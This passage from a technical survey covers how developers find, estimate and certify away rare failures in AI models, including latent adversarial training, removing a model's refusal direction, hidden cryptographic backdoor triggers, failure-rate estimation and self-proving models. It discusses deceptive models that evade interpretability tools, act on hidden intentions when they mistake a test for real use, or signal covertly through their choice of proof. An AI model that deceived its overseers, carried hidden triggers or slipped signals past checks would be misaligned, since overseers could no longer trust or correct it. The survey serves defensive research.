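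A later test found that LAT can create a new weakness. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat on 520 harmful requests. Earlier work had shown that refusal in language models depends largely on one direction in the activations, so they found and removed this direction in each version. The version trained with embedding attacks still refused 38% of requests, the original 20%, and the LAT version 17%. The difference between the last two could be chance, but the LAT version clearly did worse than the one trained with embedding attacks.

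LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective at disabling refusal in all three versions. This attack requires access to a model's activations, so it matters mainly for openly available models. It does not test whether LAT removes hidden triggers.

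### Internal states that no input produces

Casper and colleagues note that some of the activations used in LAT do not correspond to any real input. They regard this as an advantage, because the adversary can reach failures that no known input produces. But training against activations that no input can produce may use up some of the model's capacity or make it refuse more often, with no benefit in use. A large change to the activations can also turn the representation of a dangerous request into that of a harmless one. The model would then be right to answer, and penalising it would train it to refuse harmless requests.

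Real triggers may also produce activations outside the allowed set. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. The choice of layer matters especially for a cryptographic trigger. If the adversary acts after the model has checked for the factors of RSA-2048, it may only have to change the signal that carries the result. If it acts before the check, it needs activations that represent the correct factors, and finding those is as hard as finding the factors. Attacking several layers improves the chance of acting in the right place, but a developer who doesn't know where the check happens can't be sure.

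### Training against the tool that finds failures

Relaxed adversarial training depends on tools that reveal what a network is doing, and training can make those tools less reliable. Christiano warned that many rounds of removing failures people can understand might leave only failures they can't. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a hidden failure and a tool detects it in 18 of them. If the developer discards those 18, two of the remaining 82 models (2.4%) have the failure. If the developer instead trains the 18 until the tool finds nothing, and six of them pass only because the failure has become harder to detect, all 100 models pass the test but eight still have the failure.

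Christiano concluded that developers should train against such a tool only if they have great confidence in it. Otherwise, they should treat any potential catastrophic failure it reveals as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Hubinger was more optimistic, arguing that the tool has to work only until a model starts trying to deceive its overseer. If training prevents models from reaching that point, the developer faces the ordinary problem of overfitting to an imperfect measure, which Hubinger thought was solvable. His argument depends on catching the problem early, and a developer whose tool has missed the start of deception may have no way to find out.

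### Eliciting bad contexts

In 2025 Irving and colleagues posed a related problem called eliciting bad contexts. AISI describes it as the question of whether an AI system contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it might behave maliciously. A model with a keyword trigger must contain something that detects the keyword, so in principle someone could recover the keyword from the model's parameters. A solution could provide training data that closely resembles deployment conditions, including the rare ones that matter most.

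Kaneko provides an encouraging result for simple triggers. In one experiment, a backdoor worked only when the input contained all of its secret strings. A search program with access to the model's parameters looked for text that made the bad output likely, and the defender used this text to propose triggers. The defender then ran the model on the proposed triggers and trained a second model to predict which inputs would set off the backdoor. With one or two secret strings, this took no more examples than training on correct labels. With three to eight strings it took about three times as many, and with ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the search program was given the exact text of the bad output, which a developer looking for an unknown failure would not have.

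If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can work for every model, because Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor keeps its triggers hidden even from someone who can read all the parameters. AISI therefore asks whether the problem is solvable but not trivial for some simple kind of model, such as a small circuit that makes decisions using a set of rough rules. For the RSA-2048 model, a developer who could read the parameters perfectly would learn only the number and the rule for checking its factors. The developer could then remove the rule or train on an internal state in which the check succeeds, but still could not write the input that causes the failure.

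## Estimating the failure rate that remains

A developer who can't remove every failure still has to decide whether the model fails rarely enough to release. Random testing is slow because, by the rule of three, it takes about three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A developer may need fewer tests if they concentrate them where failures are likely, extrapolate from near misses, or calculate the rate from the model's internal activations.

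### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution $q$ that contains more failures than the real distribution $p$, then corrects for the difference. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i) \quad\text{with each } x_i \text{ drawn from } q$$

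If an input is 500 times as common in the test as in real use, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every input on which the model can fail.

Suppose one road in 1,000 is icy, and a driving program crashes on one icy road in 1,000, or one road in a million overall. A tester draws half the test roads from ordinary traffic and half from icy roads only. In 10,000 tests, about 5,000 roads are icy and about five end in a crash. Icy roads are about 500 times as common in the tests as in ordinary traffic, so each crash gets a weight of about 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is $5\times0.002/10{,}000$, or one in a million. A test on 10,000 roads drawn only from ordinary traffic would have a 99% chance of producing no crashes.

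Now suppose the program also crashes on 10% of dry roads with a level crossing, which make up one road in 10,000. The true rate is then 11 per million. But 95% of tests contain no crash at a level crossing, so their estimates stay near one per million. The other 5% usually contain one such crash, with a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 200 per million. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will probably get about one-eleventh of the true rate. If the tester had drawn only icy roads, the estimate would be too low even on average.

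The tester therefore needs to know where failures cluster, which is hard to learn from an agent that hardly ever fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used data from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail often early in training. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from a starting situation $x$. To test the final agent, they drew random situations, kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and ran the agent only on those. A situation with a predicted failure probability of 1% thus had a 10% chance of being included. If the predictions were exact, this rule would give the estimate with the least variance.

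They tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

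The estimates in the last two rows were within a factor of 3 of the true rate at least 95% of the time. Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes, fewer than random testing would have needed to measure its failure rate. The predictor saved less when estimating the rate than when finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

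The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If the predictor gives a dangerous situation too low a value, the test will rarely include it, as with the level crossings. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid by using a predictor that gives higher values to situations unlike any in its training data. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, formalises a similar assumption. The tester's guess about where catastrophes occur must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it covers the real catastrophes up to a known factor. The number of tests then depends on that factor rather than on how rare catastrophes are. Such a guess may be very difficult to find, according to the post.

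Importance sampling can also be applied to a language model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results. In one refinement, the altered model generates only the first few tokens and the original model generates the rest, which keeps the sampling distribution closer to the original model's and reduces the variance. The method estimates the failure rate only for the chosen prompts.

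### Extrapolating from near misses

If a model refuses a dangerous request 99,999 times in 100,000, an ordinary test will almost certainly record a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the remaining risk using a query's elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries. A million queries with a probability of one in a million each have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer.

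Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probabilities in a large set of queries from those in a small one. They first convert each probability to a score, $\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x))$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the share of queries above a level $s$ often follows

$$\log \Pr[\psi(x) > s] \approx a s + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ in $\log \Pr(\text{score} > s) = as + b$ come from a fit to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $s = -(\log n + b)/a$.

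Under this formula, the exponent of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-6}$, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The formula then predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-4.5}$ and one in 100,000 will exceed about $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04%.

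In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, were too low 72% of the time.

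To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, so harmful answers worded differently did not count. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half. All the tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas a public chatbot may receive billions of queries.

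Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the fitting procedure is biased towards overestimating risk, the safer mistake, for almost any sample sizes a developer would choose. The bias can reverse if the test misses a rare kind of query with a high failure rate. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, but 100,000 real queries will contain about ten, and a line fitted to the other queries carries no information about them.

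### Calculating from the inside

Importance sampling needs examples of failure and extrapolation needs near misses, but testing a model with a well-hidden trigger may produce neither. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the failure rate from the model's structure instead. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, multiplying their individual rates gives a failure rate of $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is far too low for testing to produce a failure.

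Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a case where calculating an output's probability must work better than searching for inputs that produce it. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. If a model outputs the SHA-256 value of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate at $2^{-256}$.

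They tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code, and the task was to estimate how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the model 4.3 billion times. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Two of the four methods used importance sampling:

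- One raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it favoured the target.
- Another moved through whole inputs one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs.
- A baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest other score.

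To see how recombination helps, suppose the model outputs the target when two internal signals add up to more than 10, and three test inputs give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 2). None of these sums reaches 10. But if the signals are independent, any first value can occur with any second value, which gives nine combinations. One of these, 6 + 5, exceeds 10, so the estimated probability of the target output is one in nine. With 65,000 inputs, there are more than 4 billion combinations. If high values of the two signals never occur together, the estimate is too high.

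Both importance samplers beat the decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. This ranking depended on a correction. The importance samplers often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the scoring rule is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

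Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that accepts estimates of zero and needs no such adjustment. Quadratic logit decomposition was the strongest of the older methods, but it overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. They also introduced a method that starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. The method keeps the activations closest to producing the target, copies them, and changes the copies at random without letting them drop below the cutoff for being kept. It repeats this until they produce the target. If a tenth survive each of seven rounds, the estimate is $10^{-7}$.

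The new method usually performed better when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it performed better when the scoring penalised underestimates far more heavily. That bias may suit a developer who is checking for catastrophes. Both methods can count activations that no real input produces, and the tests again covered only models with up to four layers.

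Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without using any samples. This is more efficient than random sampling, but their networks have random, untrained weights, so the result doesn't yet show that the approach works on trained models.

### How adversarial training distorts the estimate

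Adversarial training removes the failures that a search can find, and importance sampling counts those same failures. If the developer in the driving example trains the program until it stops crashing on ice, the typical estimate falls from one in a million to zero, but the true rate falls only from 11 to 10 per million. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because it involves finding failures and training on them. An estimate based on the search used in training therefore partly measures how well the model has learned the examples that search found.

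Uesato and colleagues saw something like this when they replayed the situations in which an agent had failed during training. One of the five humanoid agents handled all of them but still failed in other situations. The car agents had gone through a form of adversarial training. Fewer than 20 of their training situations could occur in the test, and none of those caused a crash, yet the agents still crashed once in every 200 to 2,700 random episodes. These results show that old failures can give a misleading estimate of the current rate, but the researchers didn't compare an estimate with the true rate before and after adversarial training. Nugent and Deng's Chair-Full experiment comes closer to that comparison. Adversarial training looked much less effective once they added failures found in other networks, but they measured the worst loss, not a rate.

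This distortion does not always occur. The predictor trained on weaker agents still gave good estimates for the adversarially trained cars, presumably because the cars' remaining failures resembled those of the weaker agents. A developer can also guard against it by keeping one search method out of training and using it only for the final estimate.

Training can distort forecasts too. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their own worst failures easier to forecast. At first this often made the failures worse, because the forecasts tended to be too high and raising the true risk closed the gap. They then blocked every update that would raise the risk on any task. This reduced both the forecast error and the worst failures in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and in a small navigation task. But the training data included examples of the rare kind of failure,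 and a developer can't supply examples of a failure nobody has found.

Wu and Hilton hope that lowering an activation-based estimate of the failure rate could remove failures that no search finds. This approach may have the same problem, because a model could lower the estimate from quadratic logit decomposition by keeping both signals low on every sampled input, while a rare trigger still raised both.

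### Attackers who choose the input

All these estimates are averages over a stated distribution of inputs. If a model fails on one input in a billion, someone who finds that input can make the model fail every time. Similarly, a deliberate attack defeated the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random noise. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and note that attackers may adapt.

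As a partial remedy, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs and estimating how likely it is to cause a failure, even if it never has. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker with a better method than the red team's.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a distribution that gives some probability to every input that could arise in use. If the true rate were zero, the model would never fail in use. But many of those inputs would be far rarer than one in a billion, and researchers have checked the methods above only down to about that rate. The Alignment Research Center replies that the estimate doesn't have to be that precise to expose a model that hides bad intentions. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on those intentions, whereas a harmless model would almost never carry out a complex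 catastrophic plan by accident.

This argument doesn't help with a trigger that only an outsider can produce, such as the valid signature that activates the backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

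## Guarantees that hold for every input

Search, testing and estimation can all miss a failure. Ruling out failures requires a certificate, a proof that the loss stays below a bound for every input in the allowed set. Researchers can produce certificates for some tasks, and a few of these proofs start from an average.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

A developer can sometimes turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right, with high probability, on every input. This requires a rule that links the answer on one input to the answers on others. Polynomials over a finite field have such a rule. In the simplest finite fields, the numbers run from 0 to $q-1$ for some prime $q$, and arithmetic wraps back to 0 at $q$.

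Suppose the right answer $P(x)$ is a polynomial of degree 3, and a program computes it correctly on 99% of inputs. To find $P(x)$, the developer draws a random $h$ and runs the program on $x+h$, $x+2h$, $x+3h$ and $x+4h$. These points lie on a line through $x$. Along the line $P$ is a cubic in one variable, so four values determine it:

$$P(x) = 4P(x+h) - 6P(x+2h) + 4P(x+3h) - P(x+4h)$$

For example, let $P(x)=x^3$ and $q=101$, and suppose the program is wrong at $x=10$. With $h=7$, the developer queries 17, 24, 31 and 38, and the program returns 65, 88, 97 and 29. The formula gives $260-528+388-29=91$. This is correct because $10^3=1{,}000$ leaves a remainder of 91 when divided by 101.

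Since $h$ is random, each of the four points is equally likely to be any number in the field, whatever $x$ is. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is at most 4%. This holds even for inputs on which the program always fails. Repeating the procedure with new values of $h$ and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to at most 0.5% with three repetitions and to less than two in a million with eleven.

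The 1% error rate must apply to inputs drawn uniformly from the field, and the program's errors must be fixed before the developer draws $h$. The program must also be close to a low-degree polynomial, which a developer can test. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests*, describes a test that queries $d+2$ points on a random line and always accepts a polynomial of degree $d$. If the program differs from every such polynomial on a small share $\delta$ of inputs, the test rejects it with probability at least $\delta/2$. Passing many such tests shows that the program is close to some polynomial, but it may be the wrong one.

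A few other tasks have a similar structure. In the discrete logarithm problem, the task is to find the exponent $x$ for which $g^x$ equals a given number $b$ modulo a prime, where $g$ is fixed. The developer can multiply $b$ by $g^r$ for a random $r$, run the program on the product and subtract $r$ from its answer. As *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) explains, this turns a program that solves a share $p$ of cases into one that solves each case with probability at least $p$. Anyone can check an answer by computing $g^x$, so the developer can retry with a new $r$ until an answer is correct. Even if $p=1\%$, at least one of 460 attempts succeeds with 99% probability.

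Tasks that call for machine learning rarely have such a rule. Adding a random image to a photograph of a cat produces coloured static, which has no correct label. No known formula recovers "cat" from the labels of four such images. Even for polynomials, the method depends on the kind of arithmetic. Over the real numbers, if the inputs are lists of zeros and ones, the number of queries must grow with the length of the list.

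### A majority vote over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for each input without any algebraic rule. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr[f(x+\eta)=c] \quad\text{with}\quad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

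If $f$ gives the most common class with probability $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer after any change to $x$ with a total length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier that would lose the most votes when a change $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its probability of giving the original class falls to

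$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a change of length 1 lowers the probability from 99% to 63% at worst, which is still a majority. A change of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%. Because the proof covers the worst possible $f$, it needs no assumptions about the network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

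The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on images with random noise added failed on every attacked image. Smoothing also trains on noisy images, but the noise is much stronger, and the trained classifier labels each new input by a vote over noisy copies of it.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. For each image, they use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p$. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certification took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, where they tested 500 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate for the stated length.

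| Length of change | Best noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels.

Certifying a larger radius soon takes too many noisy copies of the image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, and doubling it at the same $\sigma$ would take roughly $5\times10^{14}$ copies. Raising $\sigma$ also enlarges the radius, but the added noise hides more of the image.

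High dimension adds to the difficulty. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, or 167 times the certified radius of 1.16. The noisy copies look so unlike ordinary photographs that the developer has to train $f$ on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, a practical way to avoid training from scratch that cleans up each noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it.

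The certificate is also weak against small changes to every pixel. Changing all $d$ values by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of less than one level out of 255 per value. Covering the usual 8 levels would take a radius of about 12. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger $\sigma$ and so a larger radius. This partly offsets the growth in $\sqrt d$, but their radii for full-size images are still far below 12.

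### Bounds computed through the network

Certified training usually targets small changes to every pixel. Its simplest tool is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of inputs through the network and computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

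$$\underline z = \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,\underline{x}_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,\overline{x}_i$$

Swapping the limits gives the upper bound $\overline z$.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x-0.5)$. Its margin is $z=h_1-h_2$, and its answer is right when $z$ is positive. The original input is $x=1$.

| Permitted change | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Computed range of $z$ | True value of $z$ |
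|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Always 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 | Always 0.5 |

For changes of up to 0.2, the lower limit is positive, which proves that the network is always right. For changes of up to 0.3, the lower limit is −0.1, so the proof fails, although the network still makes no mistakes. No single input reaches that limit, because it combines $h_1=0.7$, which requires $x=0.7$, with $h_2=0.8$, which requires $x=1.3$.

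Splitting the problem into cases can repair the proof. If the developer treats inputs below 1 and above 1 separately, the lower limit is 0.2 in both halves. Exact verifiers work similarly, usually by splitting on whether a given neuron's output is zero or positive. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the loss, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound. With the two-class cross-entropy $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and a permitted change of 0.3, any attack finds $z=0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.47. The interval bound is $z=-0.1$, which gives a loss of 0.74. If training brings the upper bound close to zero, the true worst-case loss must also be close to zero.

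However, training on the upper bound also penalises harmless features of the network. Suppose $z=h_1-v\,h_2$, where training can adjust $v$ between 0 and 1. The true lowest margin is $0.7-0.2v$, but the interval bound is $0.7-0.8v$, so reducing $v$ raises the bound four times as much as it raises the true margin. Across a whole network, this pressure leads to simpler, less accurate models.

Newer methods therefore train on a mixture of the margin found by an attack, $z_{\text{adv}}$, and the interval bound:

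$$(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline z$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the margin in the example is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. A loss computed from such a mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so the developer has to run a slower and more precise verifier after training.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second, adversarially trained network, the teacher. The network to be certified, the student, trains on the mixed loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the student's last internal activations on altered images and the teacher's on the original images. Both networks have seven layers. The verifier then spends up to ten minutes on each image.

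| Images and change per pixel | Student, unaltered images | Student, after AutoAttack | Student, certified | Certified without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 13.6% |

The teacher raised ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points and certified accuracy by at most about 1 point. On CIFAR-10 with the larger change, the gain in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

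Across all four tests, the verifier certified between 0% and 17.4% of images for the teachers themselves. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2 levels, a teacher classified 73.3% of test images correctly after AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tested. With changes of 8 levels, the figures were 41.6% and 0%. On many images, the attack found no harmful change, but the verifier could not prove that none existed.

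Certified training narrows this gap but lowers accuracy. When the allowed change was 8 levels, the student classified 55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78% for its teacher. The student's certified accuracy was 35%, less than half the 73.7% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues measured for their best adversarially trained network, though that network was much larger and had far more training data. De Palma notes that networks built to limit how fast their outputs can change do better than these on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, so other certified methods can exceed 35%.

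### Answers that come with a proof

Smoothing and interval bounds can show that an answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong. When the right label is unknown, as it usually is in use, neither method can tell the difference. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove each answer to a verifier, a fast program that people write and analyse by hand. The verifier may ask the model questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. The theory uses three definitions:

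- *Completeness*: some honest prover can convince the verifier of the right answer on every input.
- *Soundness*: on every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, whatever model produced it.
- *Verifiability*: the share $\beta$ of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the trained model gives an answer that the verifier accepts.

Completeness and soundness are worst-case properties of the verifier, while verifiability is an average-case property of the model. Together, soundness and verifiability imply that the model answers correctly on at least a fraction $\beta-s$ of inputs. Soundness holds even against a model that has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. A model with a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, could start giving wrong answers, but the verifier would still reject them.

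Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both inputs and that

$$84\times(-1)+30\times3=6$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides any sum of their multiples, such as $3 \times 30 - 84 = 6$, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answers 3, no proof exists, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. If it answers 12, the verifier finds that 12 does not divide 30. The soundness error $s$ is therefore zero.

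The experiments used a small network built like a language model, with 6.3 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the network imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. An annotated version of transcript learning also shows the network intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the numbers in the proof.

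| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

At the rates in the last row, the self-proving network would give about 960 proved answers, 26 right answers without a valid proof, and 14 wrong answers for 1,000 pairs. The verifier would reject all the wrong answers. The network trained on answers alone makes fewer mistakes, about two in 1,000, but a user cannot tell which answers are wrong.

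This guarantee does not depend on how well training went. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning converges under a concavity assumption that neural networks generally violate. If training fails, however, the only effect is that the verifier accepts fewer of the model's proofs. Someone who chooses the inputs could make the verifier reject every answer, but not accept a wrong one. The user therefore needs a safe option after a rejection, such as trying again or asking a person.

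Language models are now commonly trained to reason with the same kind of reward, and Amit and colleagues regard that work as an application of their method. But rewarding a model for passing a verifier's checks during training gives no guarantee about its later answers unless the verifier checks those too.

Proofs can be harder to produce than answers, and training a model to produce them may make its answers less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using a fixed solver to find the answer and a second model to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

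Self-proving models also need a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues' training methods require a separate model for each task. In theory, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though the honest prover may need enormous computation. The verifier must also check reliably. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. A person reading a long argument may skip a step, and a neural network acting as verifier has worst-case errors of its own.

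*Neural Interactive Proofs* describes a related kind of proof, a "proof of inference", which shows that an output came from a particular model. This could reveal that a company had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it would not show that the answer was right.

### Stating what counts as failure

A certificate rules out only the failures that someone has described precisely enough for a program to check. For example, the verifier for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 accepts the coefficients −1 and 3 as proof that the answer is 6, but it also accepts 4 and −11, because $84\times(-1)+30\times3$ and $84\times4-30\times11$ both equal 6. A model could therefore send a hidden signal through its choice of proof, even if every answer passed the check.

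A wrong divisor or a changed image label takes one line to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm or deception. Whether a chemistry answer is dangerous depends partly on what the reader already knows, and whether a statement is deceptive depends on both its wording and what the model represents as true.

A developer could use a trained classifier as the definition, but the certificate would then inherit the classifier's mistakes. For example, a proof that every output scored below the threshold of Redwood's injury filter would not have ruled out the story about the man whose eyes explode.

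In 2018 Christiano named two obstacles to verification, the complexity of neural networks and the lack of a specification. He thought complexity might be manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and the model satisfied the property being verified by a comfortable margin. The lack of a specification looked to him more like a fatal problem, but he suggested several ways around it.

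One option is to use a learned model of the overseer as the specification. The developer would still have to trust that model, but it would not have to run in deployment, so it could be very slow and thorough. Verifying a fast model against it could then give the fast model the same reliability.

Amplification builds a stronger overseer out of many calls to a simpler process. If developers have a trusted model of the simple process, they can derive a trusted model of the stronger overseer and use it as the specification for the next, more capable system. The first step still needs a specification from another source. Christiano hoped that developers could make that step easier by restricting it to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

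Christiano's most unusual suggestion is verification without a formal specification. A proof that checks every input separately would be exponentially long. A proof can be much shorter if the adversary may also use imaginary attacks, because ruling out this larger set can be simpler than ruling out the real attacks one at a time. Interval bounds already work this way. In the two-neuron example, they allow $h_1=0.7$ and $h_2=0.8$ together, which no input produces. Christiano proposed extending a catastrophe detector to judge imaginary attacks too, then searching for one it would flag. If none existed, the result would be statistical assurance instead of an ordinary proof. He considered none of these ideas satisfactory on its own.

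The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the specification problem seemed to rule out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. He accepted that verification might in theory pass guarantees from one model to another, but expected this to take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques rely on unlimited, fast access to the specification, but consulting an overseer is slow. The developer would also have to generalise from a limited number of the overseer's judgements to every possible input.

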